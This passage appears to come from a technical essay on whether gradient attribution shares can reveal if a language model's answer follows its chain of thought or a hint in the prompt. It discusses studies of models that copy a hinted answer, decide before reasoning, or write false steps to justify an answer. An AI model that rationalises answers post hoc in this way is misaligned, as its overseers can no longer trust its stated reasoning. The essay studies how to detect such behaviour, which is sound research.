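A method that counts only direct links would give the question and the hint equal weight. More sentences create many more routes, but the formula A(I − A)⁻¹ adds up the influence along all of them, where A is the matrix of link weights and I is the identity matrix.

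To test this, Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into school maths problems that were several sentences long. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if it received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE covered more sentences than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average improvement was 40%. It also did better in every deletion test they report.

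Coverage rose mostly with scores that replace parts of the text. With one of these, coverage on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.196 to 0.458. With integrated gradients, coverage rose from 0.551 to 0.635 on the smaller Llama model and from 0.382 to 0.414 on the smaller Qwen model, but fell very slightly on the two larger models. So recursion seems to help gradient scores less, at least on this measure.

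CAGE can't produce a prompt share, because each sentence's incoming weights add up to 1, so all the influence eventually goes back to the prompt and the prompt's total is always 1. This holds even if the model made an arithmetic mistake and wrote 294 instead of 252, or added a fact it learned in training. The useful comparison is then between the hint and the rest of the prompt. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

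CAGE may suit the question better than FlashTrace in one respect. FlashTrace's formulas explain the hidden states at the positions of the reasoning tokens, but the model chooses each token using the hidden states at the position before it. The second hop therefore measures what contributed to the hidden states at "42", which the model computes after it has written "42". When CAGE uses masking, it measures how the probability of writing a sentence changes, which is closer to explaining why the model wrote it.

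Yuan and colleagues criticise FlashTrace for following only a few hops. In one of their examples, a model uses an officer's cap in a photograph. The relevant image patch ranks 164th out of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest single route through the reasoning, and 2nd when all routes are included. Their method, which adds up all routes as CAGE does, also beats FlashTrace on MMStar, a set of visual reasoning problems. When they deleted the highest-scoring image patches first, the average probability of the original response was 0.352 with their scores and 0.394 with FlashTrace's (lower is better). But their method also computes the links between tokens differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra routes. In Pan and colleagues' test, extra hops brought no improvement.

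The strongest results for recursion come from long conversations. Tang and colleagues use the term "provenance collapse" for the underlying problem, in which the original source gets a low score because the model has already put its content into a later message and can use that message instead. In one example, an airline's assistant promises that travel insurance will cover a full refund. Direct attribution gives the highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Recursive tracing leads to the assistant's earlier decision about eligibility, and from there to the health reason the customer gave.

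Across four open models, direct attribution found 11–38% of the original sources, while recursive attribution found 82–94%. This gain is far larger than FlashTrace's, probably because the tests measure different things. Pan and colleagues rank only the input tokens, so a direct method isn't penalized for giving most of its attribution to the reasoning. In the conversations, a direct method can fill its few top places with recent messages and miss the source.

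However, Tang and colleagues used language models to label which earlier turns each statement depends on. These labels reflect where the information appears in the text, which may not be where the model got it. In many of their tests, one model traced a conversation that another had written. The labels might also miss a hint that changed an answer without being mentioned. Their scores came from attention, text similarity and deletion, so the results don't show how well gradients would do.

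### Which reasoning tokens have strong gradients

One could recurse with gradients alone by summing −log p over the reasoning tokens after the first backward pass, weighting each token by its score, and backpropagating again. This would take only one more pass per hop, but the problem of uneven confidence would return. If the model was 99% certain when it copied "42" into its reasoning, that token's gradient would contain a factor of only 0.01, and the second hop might miss the word that links the reasoning to the hint.

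*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which tokens would stand out instead. Its method improves a model's answers without changing the model's weights. It inserts a short series of hidden states between the prompt and the response, halfway up the network, and adjusts them until the model accepts its own answer or has made ten attempts. Yu and colleagues used the L2 norm of the gradient to measure how strongly the prediction of each response token responds to the inserted states. They then averaged the results for five kinds of token: formatting, connecting words, content, words that announce the answer, and the answer itself.

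Connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "then" had the strongest gradients on all three sets of science and mathematics questions. Yu and colleagues conclude that the inserted states mainly affect how the model moves from one step to the next. They ran this analysis only on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

A reasoning share measures how much the answer would respond to a slight change in "therefore". Yu and colleagues instead measured how much the model's prediction of "therefore" responds to earlier hidden states that they had inserted and adjusted, rather than to the embeddings of ordinary text. So their finding doesn't mean that connecting words take up most of the reasoning share.

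The model's confidence may also explain part of the pattern. A gradient of this kind contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the token, so less certain tokens tend to have larger gradients. A model often has several reasonable ways to begin its next step, so it could easily be less certain of "therefore" than of a closing bracket or the second digit of a number it has already calculated. Comparing only tokens with similar probabilities would show whether connecting words still stand out.

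## Does a high prompt share mean a shortcut and a high reasoning share reasoning?

Jia and colleagues interpret a higher prompt share as more reliance on a shortcut, and a higher reasoning share as more reliance on the chain of thought. Both interpretations can be wrong, even after a correction for length. The prompt share may be high because the model has to use the prompt again to solve the problem properly, and the reasoning share may be high even when the answer depends only on the last number in the reasoning.

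### Good reasons to reread the prompt

Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and offers (A) Lyon, (B) Paris, (C) Nice and (D) Lille. The model writes that the French government sits in Paris, so Paris is the capital, and answers "B". Nothing in its reasoning connects Paris with B, so the model has to look up the letter in the prompt, and the options should get a high gradient.

This sound reasoning does badly on Jia and colleagues' other measures too. An observer who sees only the reasoning knows that the answer is Paris but not which letter it has. If all four letters are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, which is the maximum. If the model is certain of B with the full text and can only guess among the letters when a mask hides the prompt, the KL measure of the direct path is also

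1 · log(1 / 0.25) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

Another model might write general remarks about European capitals and copy B from a hint. Its entropy and KL are also 1.39, and its prompt share may be just as high. The gradient should fall on the options in the first model and on the hint in this one, but the prompt share adds up the whole prompt, so it doesn't show this difference.

In a real model, the hidden state at the word "Paris" may already contain the letter, so the model might still answer B when the mask hides the prompt. That would lower the KL but not necessarily the prompt share, because the gradient passes back through that hidden state to the options. The missing letter doesn't hinder oversight, since an overseer can read the options too.

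Many models write something like "so B is correct" before they finish reasoning. The model can then copy the letter from its reasoning into its answer, and the prompt share may fall even though the model solved the problem the same way. Part of the difference that Jia and colleagues found between two models on GPQA could therefore come from how often each model names the letter early. Comparing only responses that name the letter early would remove this problem.

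Instructions about format can have a similar effect. In the 2026 paper version of *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tell models to write "The best answer is: (X)" and stress that they must use this format. The words "The best answer is" then depend on the instruction, whichever option the model chooses.

A model may also need to take numbers from the prompt. For 84 × 3 ÷ 7, it could write the correct plan "multiply the first two numbers and divide by the third" and then take all three numbers from the question. In code, a proper repair keeps most of the faulty program, so it copies many of its tokens from the prompt. A hardcoded table copies the expected outputs from the prompt, so both could have a high prompt share. Jia and colleagues' trained models relied heavily on such tables, so their experiment provides little evidence about how a proper repair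 would score.

### Copying the last number

The reasoning share can be high because the model copies a single number from its reasoning. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) studied this in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. When the models wrote freely, their answers matched the last number in the reasoning 96–97% of the time overall and 91–96% of the time when the answer was wrong. These figures alone don't suggest a shortcut, since a calculation normally ends with its result, right or wrong.

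To find out what the models used, Liu took problems that each model had solved, altered the reasoning, and let the model give its final answer again. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Reasoning that the model received | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Correct result, all other numbers changed | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Wrong result, all other numbers correct | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
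| Cut off before the result | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| None | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

(The samples differ slightly between rows. Gemma's scores are low partly because the inserted text did not suit its chat format.)

In the arithmetic example, changing every number in the reasoning except the result might give "51 × 8 = 119, 119 ÷ 2 = 36". Qwen and Llama still answered such problems correctly almost every time, even though the steps are nonsense. When only the result was changed, as in "84 × 3 = 252, 252 ÷ 7 = 57", they gave the wrong result in more than 90% of cases.

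The models hardly used the correct steps when there was a number to copy, even though the steps contained usable information. When Liu cut off the reasoning before the result, Qwen solved 39.9% of the problems, far more than without any reasoning. About three quarters of the problems the models solved in this condition needed only one more operation.

Liu did not compute gradient shares. But an answer that copies a number from the reasoning should be sensitive mainly to that number, so the reasoning share could be equally high whether the calculation is correct or nonsense.

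The original solutions may still have been sound. Liu's tests begin after the reasoning is complete, and Liu makes no claim about how the model came to write 36. The model may have calculated the number step by step, and copying the result of a correct calculation is a sensible way to answer.

The models copied a number in the last position much more often when it was presented as the answer. When Liu added "the answer is X" after the correct result, with X a wrong number, Qwen copied X in 89% of cases and Llama in 88%. When the added text was "Note: X", Qwen copied it in 21% and Llama in 34%.

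Larger models were more selective about which numbers they copied. Qwen2.5-7B copied a wrong number in 9.5% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 4.5% to 31.7%, depending on the kind of number. The larger Llama model also depended more on the intermediate steps. Changing them while keeping the correct result lowered its accuracy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the 1-billion-parameter version.

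Copying may matter less when the answer is a letter. On GSM8K, rearranging the steps left the three models with 68–87% of the benefit they got from reasoning. On logic puzzles with three lettered options, Qwen kept 44% and Llama 21%. Liu points out that the puzzles also differ from the maths problems in other ways, so the absence of a number to copy may not be the only reason for the lower percentages.

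These results also suggest another explanation for an earlier finding. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used integrated gradients to measure how much each part of the reasoning contributes to the answer. It reports that a chain of thought tends to be effective when this contribution rises from beginning to end. A model that copies the last number in its reasoning would produce the same rise, whether or not the earlier steps made sense.

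### The effect of a closing line

Researchers often alter parts of a chain of thought to find out which steps matter. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that copying can distort such experiments. Many worked solutions end with "The answer is X". When Garcia altered the last third of these solutions, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. With only the closing line removed beforehand, the same kind of alteration cost 4 points. (The paper gives the same 76-point drop for a set of 100 problems and a set of 300, so the exact ratio of about 19 is uncertain.)

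In solutions that never state their result, the first steps mattered most. Garcia used 60 artificial problems whose solutions begin by assigning the important quantities to named variables. Altering these first steps lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, from 80% to 3%, while altering the last steps lowered it only to 70%.

Garcia also combined correct and altered steps with correct and wrong closing lines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

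| Steps | Closing line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Altered | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Altered | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

Garcia concludes that the closing line matters far more than the steps. This is clearly true when the line is correct, since altering the steps then lowers accuracy by at most 5 points. But when the line is wrong, correct steps raise Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model does use them to some extent.

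Another test gave the models correct steps with a wrong closing line. Qwen2.5-7B followed that line every time, Mistral-7B 98% of the time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B 1%. Model size may not explain the whole decline, because Garcia used a stronger version of the wrong ending for the smaller models. Differences in wording may also explain why Qwen2.5-7B copied so few of Liu's wrong numbers.

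A closing line could dominate a reasoning share in the same way. One could check by deleting the line and recomputing the share. If it drops sharply, most of the original share probably came from copying.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

A model may also choose its answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox and colleagues looked for evidence of this in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They asked four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

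They recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning, and averaged it over 500 training questions per task according to the answer that the model later gave:

w = (average hidden state before "yes") − (average hidden state before "no")

They then checked on 500 new questions whether a hidden state's similarity to w predicted the answer. In a separate test, they took 50 correct responses per model and task and replaced the reasoning either with "..." or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models:

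| Task | AUROC of the prediction | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Accurately predicting the answer from a hidden state doesn't prove that the model has already computed it. One question describes a soldier at Iwo Jima who speaks into his iPhone. A hidden state that encodes only the presence of an iPhone in 1945 would predict the answer, even if the model computed it only later.

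Removing the reasoning is a more direct test, and it seldom changed the answers. But the prompt still contained solved examples with full reasoning, which probably made it easier for the models to answer without their own. Predictions were worst on the logic questions, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on those questions from 65% to 90%.

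The anachronism questions show most clearly why a high reasoning share can mislead. The models almost never needed their reasoning to reach the answer, yet when given a wrong version of that reasoning, they followed it more than half the time. So an answer can be sensitive to the reasoning even when the model would have given the same answer without it. The reasoning share could be high in such a case, but Cox and colleagues did not measure it.

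They also tested whether the direction w influences the answer, by adding multiples of it to the hidden states while the model wrote. This changed the answer more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. However, they also added it at the answer's own tokens, which they acknowledge may have biased the choice of answer directly.

In one example, the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and its new answer followed from this claim. A high reasoning share would be accurate here because the answer fits the text, but it would not show that the model invented the claim to support the answer. GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 200 responses with changed answers and found that only 47 made false claims that supported the answer. Another 40 made true claims that didn't support the answer, and 108 made false claims that didn't support it, so the intervention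 often just damaged the model's reasoning.

Early commitment may be less common in models trained to reason at length. For GPT-OSS 20B, prediction worked well only on the anachronisms, and adding w hardly changed any answers. Garcia also found that models settled fewer than 5% of their answers early while writing. The two results need not conflict, because Garcia's main tests used multi-step maths problems, which are harder to answer immediately than a question about an iPhone in 1945.

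Another clue is how many of the written steps affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes steps one at a time and counts how often the answer changes. By this measure, 91% of DeepSeek-R1's steps mattered on GSM8K. The paper also reports 37% for a MiniMax model, though possibly on a different task. A low figure could mean that the model had its answer before writing the steps, or that several steps contain the same information.

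### Shortcuts in the intermediate steps

An answer can also depend on intermediate steps that contain a shortcut. This would be hardest to notice in a model that reasons without words. A model trained with COCONUT, for example, feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word at each step.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used COCONUT to train Llama 3 8B on data with planted shortcuts. In one experiment, option C was correct in about 75% of the training questions, while the test questions had no such bias. When the trained model made a mistake, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original questions.

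The other experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Before each training question, Zhang and colleagues inserted a passage related to the correct answer. For example, a remark about Trump visiting China might come before a question about who is president of the United States. These were the approximate results on new questions:

| Test questions | Trained with the passages | Trained without them |
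|---|---|---|
| Passage points to the correct answer | nearly 100% | just over 60% |
| No passage | 13% | just over 60% |
| Passage points to a wrong answer | nearly 0% | just over 60% |

The share of errors that matched the wrong passage was 20% after one round of training and nearly 100% from the second round on. The first round used only written reasoning, and in the second, hidden vectors began to replace the written steps. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors encourage shortcuts, but a second round on the same biased data could have had a similar effect even if all the reasoning had stayed written.

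The results show strong shortcut use, but they don't show that the vectors carried the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues also swapped the vectors between unrelated questions, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy hardly changed (60.9% before, 61.0% after). When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. The vectors therefore seem to have had little influence on the answer, and the model may have taken the shortcut directly from the prompt. This is uncertain because the models in the swapping test had not been trained with planted shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues suggest using gradient attribution to study what the vectors contain.

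The preference for option C poses a different problem, because none of the gradient shares would represent it. The model learned this preference during training, so it lies in the weights and not in any token of the text.

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, give clearer evidence that a model's own words can favour an answer without offering a reason for it. In their main example, the prompt is "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and". The model continues with "he learned the theory of" and then "relativity". Huang and colleagues replaced the continuation with "he studied the principle of", which they regard as equivalent in meaning, and measured the change in

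confidence = log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability of "relativity". A fall of 1 divides the odds by about 2.7. Such rewording lowered the confidence by more than 1 in 82.4% of examples for LLaMA 2-7B and 52.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

They then removed the evidence from the prompt, for instance by changing "Einstein's" to "Lily's". LLaMA's confidence in the original answer was still 2.24 higher on average with its own wording than with the alternative. For the DeepSeek model, it was higher in 58.8% of examples and slightly lower in the rest. All these percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, so there may have been as few as 17 examples.

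Huang and colleagues think the model may have built a hidden connotation of the answer into these words, perhaps intentionally. A simpler explanation is that "theory of relativity" is a set phrase. Either way, the words raise the probability of the answer without giving evidence for it. In the example for which Huang and colleagues show integrated gradients, the model's own words also had a larger total attribution than the alternative. Word choice could presumably raise a reasoning share in the same way, although they say their examples aren't strict chains of thought.

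### Distinguishing the four cases

An answer can thus be sound or unsound whether its prompt share is high or low. When the share is high, keeping the reasoning fixed and changing one part of the prompt, such as the order of the options or the value of a hint, can help show which it is. Reordering the options would also reveal a habit of choosing C, since the model would still answer C after the correct option moved.

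When the prompt share is low, the same test may show little, because the answer can come from the text of the reasoning. In that case, the model has to generate its reasoning again after the change. The examples in the table assume reasoning of about the same length in each case.

| Prompt share | Answer | Example | Observation that would identify the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sound | The model concludes "Paris" and looks up the letter B | Reorder the options and keep the reasoning: the answer changes to the new letter for Paris |
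| High | Unsound | The model writes general remarks and copies the professor's 42 | Change the guess to 57 and keep the reasoning: the answer changes to 57 |
| Low | Sound | The model calculates 252, then 36, and copies 36 | Change 84 to 91 in the question and let the model reason again: the working leads to 39, whatever the professor guesses |
| Low | Unsound | The model writes 294 to arrive at the professor's 42, and copies 42 | Change the guess to 57 and let the model reason again: the working now leads to 57 |

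## What causal effect does a gradient share measure?

A causal effect is the difference that a change makes, so defining one requires two versions of the prompt. Let p be the prompt in which the professor guesses 42, and p* the same prompt without that sentence. C(p) is the reasoning that the model writes after p, and A(p, c) is the probability that it answers 42 given prompt p and reasoning c. A researcher can vary the two separately by pasting reasoning that the model wrote for one prompt under the other. Suppose this gives the following probabilities of answering 42:

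| | Reasoning written without the guess (252, then 36) | Reasoning written with the guess (294, then 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the guess | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with the guess | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines four effects, which take these values here:

| Effect of adding the guess | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | A(p, C(p)) − A(p*, C(p*)) | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 |
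| Controlled direct, with the reasoning held at c | A(p, c) − A(p*, c) | 0.08 or 0.35, depending on c |
| Natural direct | A(p, C(p*)) − A(p*, C(p*)) | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 |
| Natural indirect | A(p*, C(p)) − A(p*, C(p*)) | 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 |

A controlled direct effect holds the reasoning at a text that the researcher chooses. The natural direct effect holds it at whatever the model would have written without the guess. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only while receiving a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. If a doctor fixes the aspirin at a normal dose, the drug does have a controlled direct effect. Holding the reasoning constant blocks the indirect path, but no variable can be held constant to block the direct path, so there is no controlled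 indirect effect.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.66 here, not 0.93. The other 0.27 arises because the guess raises the probability of 42 more when the reasoning already leads to 42.

A model's reasoning varies from run to run, so in practice these effects are averages. If Pr(c | p) is the probability that the model writes c after p, Pearl's formulas for the simplest case become

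natural direct effect = Σ Pr(c | p*) · [A(p, c) − A(p*, c)]

natural indirect effect = Σ [Pr(c | p) − Pr(c | p*)] · A(p*, c)

where the sums run over all possible reasoning texts c. Such effects are hard to measure in people, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A language model can answer the same question any number of times. Zaman and Srivastava's test, which placed hinted reasoning under the original question, is close to a measurement of the natural indirect effect.

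The formulas also require that no unmeasured factor affects both the reasoning and the answer. *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) describes a trial of therapy for depression in which the treated patients became less depressed but also took more antidepressants. A naive analysis suggested that antidepressants increase depression, almost certainly because people in more difficult circumstances are more likely to take them. Comparing finished chains of thought carries a similar risk, since a hard question may lead to both longer reasoning and a wrong answer. Pasting the same reasoning under two prompts avoids this risk.

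Of the four effects, the gradient at the guess is closest to the controlled direct effect. The backward pass holds fixed the reasoning that the model wrote, here 294 and then 42. Removing the guess while keeping that reasoning would lower the probability of 42 by 0.35. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the guess instead, with the same reasoning held fixed. It does not include any of the natural indirect effect of 0.58.

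### How strongly the prompt drives the reasoning

A linear example shows what this omission does to the shares. Suppose that the prompt, the reasoning and the answer were single numbers, with

C = aP

A = bC + dP

Raising P by 1 then raises A by d + ab, of which d is direct and ab goes through C. In a linear model, the controlled and natural direct effects are both d, and the natural indirect effect is ab. With C held fixed, however, the gradients are d for the prompt and b for the reasoning. So

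prompt share = d / (d + b)

direct part of the total effect = d / (d + ab)

The two formulas differ only in a, which measures how strongly the prompt drives the reasoning. With b = 0.9 and d = 0.3, they give:

| a | Prompt share | Direct part of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 77% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |

When a is 0.1, the model writes nearly the same reasoning whatever the professor guesses, so 77% of the guess's effect on the answer is direct. The prompt share stays at 25% because the answer's sensitivity to the reasoning doesn't depend on where that reasoning came from.

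The share also depends on the units of C. If we measured the reasoning in units a tenth as large, every value of C would be ten times larger, so a would go from 0.1 to 1 and b from 0.9 to 0.09. The prompt share would rise from 25% to 77%, even though the system hadn't changed. In a language model, all embeddings come from the same table, so they share a unit. But a nudge of a given length may still mean more at a number in the prompt than at "therefore" in the reasoning.

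One can't correct a real share by multiplying by a, because a small nudge to the guess doesn't turn "252" into a slightly different number. It slightly changes the probability that the model writes "252" at all. If L is the loss of the answer 42 after reasoning c, and e is the embedding of the guess, the derivative of the average loss has two terms:

d(average of L)/de = average of ∂L/∂e + average of L · ∂ log Pr(c | p)/∂e

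The first term is the ordinary token gradient, averaged over many samples of reasoning. The second is the mediated part, which the gradient shares leave out. Suppose the model writes one of two texts, and the loss on 42 is 0.1 after the first and 4.6 after the second. A nudge that raises the probability of the first text from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the average loss by 0.01 × 4.5 = 0.045, even if it changes neither loss. Estimating the second term takes many samples because each run produces only one text, whereas the gradient shares can be computed from a single run.

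### Routes through a transformer

Even with the text fixed, the guess can influence the answer by several routes. The gradient includes all of them except the one through the model's choice of words:

| Route from the guess to the answer | In the guess's gradient? | Blocked by a mask on the answer's attention to the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer attends to the guess | yes | yes |
| Another prompt token takes up the guess, and the answer attends to that token | yes | yes |
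| The hidden state at a reasoning token takes up the guess, and the answer attends to that token | yes | no |
| The guess changes which reasoning the model writes | no | no |

The gradient therefore measures more than the effect of the answer's attention to the prompt. Jia and colleagues use the prompt share and the KL after masking the prompt as two measures of completeness, but their mask doesn't block the part of the direct path that runs through hidden states at reasoning tokens. In this respect, the gradient matches the definition of the direct path better than the mask does.

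Pearl's path-specific effects can separate the routes. They measure what happens when a change travels only along chosen connections while all others keep the values they had before the change. Path patching, which the *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* study applied to a GPT-2 model trained to classify film reviews, uses this idea. A gradient instead adds up all the routes it includes, so a route that raises the loss can cancel one that lowers it.

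The gradient also leaves out how earlier words in the reasoning affect which later words the model chooses. If the model writes "252", then "36", and copies 36 into its answer, the gradient at "252" doesn't include its effect on the choice of "36". Most of the gradient may fall on the final "36" even though a different number in place of "252" could have led to a different result.

A large direct effect doesn't mean that the model skipped the reasoning, either. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the model has to give the capital of the last city's country. Gemma-2-27B often solved them without naming the country. The researchers used activation patching to test whether it had worked out the country internally. For example, they took the output of certain attention heads from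 a prompt asking for the calling code of a Canadian city's country and inserted it into a prompt asking for the capital of an Italian city's country. The model then gave substantial probability to Ottawa, Canada's capital, which was not the answer to either prompt.

In one such experiment, patching a single pair of heads moved the corresponding capital into the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time, and to first place more than 40% of the time. Before patching, the capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The model therefore seems to find the country first and then its capital, although all of this happens on the direct path. A 2-billion-parameter version had a much weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism.

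### Saturation and redundancy

The linear example assumed that each input has the same effect at every level. Real networks contain functions that flatten out, and there a gradient can miss a large influence. Suppose the gap m between the logits of 42 and 36 is

m = tanh(5p) + 0.5c

where p is now a number for the strength of the hint and c one for the reasoning's support for 42. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. At p = c = 1, the derivative with respect to p is about 0.0009, and the derivative with respect to c is 0.5. The prompt's gradient share is therefore about 0.2%. But setting p to zero lowers m by 1.0, and setting c to zero lowers it by 0.5, so the prompt accounts for about 67% of these changes. The table shows the same comparison for weaker hints, with c still at 1:

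| Strength of the hint, p | Prompt's gradient share | Prompt's share of the changes from removing each input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 67% |

As the hint gets stronger, its influence grows and its gradient share falls. A model that has learned to follow every hint firmly could therefore have a lower prompt share than one whose answers are still uncertain.

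Only the prompt's gradient shrinks in this example, so the shrinking doesn't cancel out of the shares the way it does for one-token answers when a model is confident and all gradients shrink. Integrated gradients would give the right proportions here because they average the slope over the whole range from 0 to 1, including the steep part.

Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose the model's reasoning openly states that the professor says 42, and the model would answer 42 if that number appeared in either the prompt or the reasoning. Without the guess, the number would appear in neither, so adding the guess has a total effect of 1. The natural direct effect is also 1, because the guess alone is enough, and so is the natural indirect effect, because the reasoning alone is enough. But the controlled direct effect with the actual reasoning held fixed is 0, because removing the guess from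 the prompt doesn't change the answer. One could therefore describe the same answer as entirely direct, entirely mediated, or not direct at all, depending on which effect one uses.

Gradient shares don't show how much an answer depends on two inputs when either one is enough to produce it. Suppose m = tanh(5(p + c)) and p = c = 1. Both gradients are about 0.00000004, so each input gets a share of 50%. Dividing by the total hides the fact that m barely responds to small changes in either input. Setting one input to 0 lowers m by less than 0.0001, while setting both to 0 lowers it by about 1. Removing one input at a time therefore misses the effect too, and a researcher has to remove both together to see it.

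*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core proof relies only on the Rashomon property, which roughly means that equally good models can differ in which features matter. For a single model whose weights are available, it's still a factual question whether the answer comes from the 42 in the prompt or the one in the reasoning. But two training runs could differ on this while giving the same answers, so it would be risky to judge a training method by the shares from one run.

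*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to whole groups instead. A gradient share already scores groups of tokens, but it puts two redundant tokens, the prompt's 42 and the reasoning's 42, in different groups.

### From a small nudge to a different number

An overseer wants to know what would happen if the professor had guessed 57 instead of 42. For a token with embedding e and a replacement with embedding e′, the gradient predicts

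change in loss ≈ gradient · (e′ − e)

The prediction holds only if the two embeddings are close together or the loss is nearly linear between them. No tokens lie between "42" and "57" in embedding space, so the model is never trained on most of the points in between and need not behave smoothly there.

Gradient shares use the L2 norm instead of this prediction, and the norm measures the effect of a nudge in the worst direction. With 2,000 numbers per embedding, a nudge in a random direction typically changes the loss by only about 2% as much as an equally long nudge in the worst direction. Replacing one number token with another doesn't move the embedding in a random direction, so it may change the loss much more than a random nudge would. But its effect relative to the worst case can vary from token to token, and using the shares to compare tokens' effects assumes that it doesn't.

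Jia and colleagues call the score a first-order linearization of the answer's sensitivity to changes in a token. They use it because measuring the exact effect of changing the reasoning would be intractable during training.

### Opposing effects and the proportion mediated

Psychologists and epidemiologists have long wanted a single number for how much of an effect goes through an intermediate variable. MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz (2007), in *Mediation Analysis*, describe the usual linear model, in which the mediated effect is the product of two coefficients, as in the ab above. In ordinary linear regression, it equals the total effect minus the direct effect, though this needn't hold in logistic regression. Dividing it by the total gives the proportion mediated:

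proportion mediated = ab / (d + ab)

A reader might take the prompt share to be the direct part of the total effect, which is the complement of the proportion mediated. But the proportion mediated can mislead when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl recounts the classic example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which promote thrombosis, so its indirect effect is protective.

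A hint could similarly push the model directly toward 42 while also making it write "let me check the professor's guess", which leads it away from 42. If d = 0.4, b = 0.6 and a = −0.5 in the linear model, the direct effect is 0.4 and the mediated effect is −0.3, so the total is 0.1. The proportion mediated is then −300%, and the direct effect is 400% of the total.

The prompt share in this case is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 40%, which looks ordinary. It would also be 40% if a were +0.5, but then both effects would push toward 42 and the direct part would be 57% of the total. Norms have no sign, so the share always stays between 0 and 1. That makes it better behaved than the proportion mediated, but it also hides the conflict between the two effects, which the proportion mediated would have revealed with its odd value of −300%.

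Both are hard to estimate when effects are small. Suppose the direct and mediated effects are both 0.05, and each measurement can be off by 0.04. The estimated proportion mediated could then be anything from 10% (0.01 out of 0.10) to 90% (0.09 out of 0.10). According to *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, the proportion is unstable with fewer than 500 participants, yet 21 of the papers it covered reported it for smaller samples. The review also notes that the proportion can be large even when the effects are too small to matter. *manymome*, a software package for such analyses, has a function that computes the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign, according to its documentation.

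A gradient share has no measurement error for a given text, apart from rounding, but it can be large even when the gradients are tiny. The overall share across many texts also depends on whether you average the shares or add the gradient totals first. If the prompt and the reasoning have totals of 9 and 1 in one response, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another, the average prompt share is 50%. Adding the totals first gives 9.1 out of 11, or 83%. Reporting the unnormalised totals alongside the shares would reveal both problems.

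The proportion mediated also depends on whether the indirect effect includes the extra effect that arises when the guess and the reasoning reinforce each other. In the opening example, Pearl's natural indirect effect is 0.58 out of a total effect of 0.93, or 62%. VanderWeele gives formulas in which the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. These formulas count the reinforcement as indirect, which gives 0.85 out of 0.93, or 91%. Both are valid, so a researcher who reports "the proportion mediated" has to specify which one it is.

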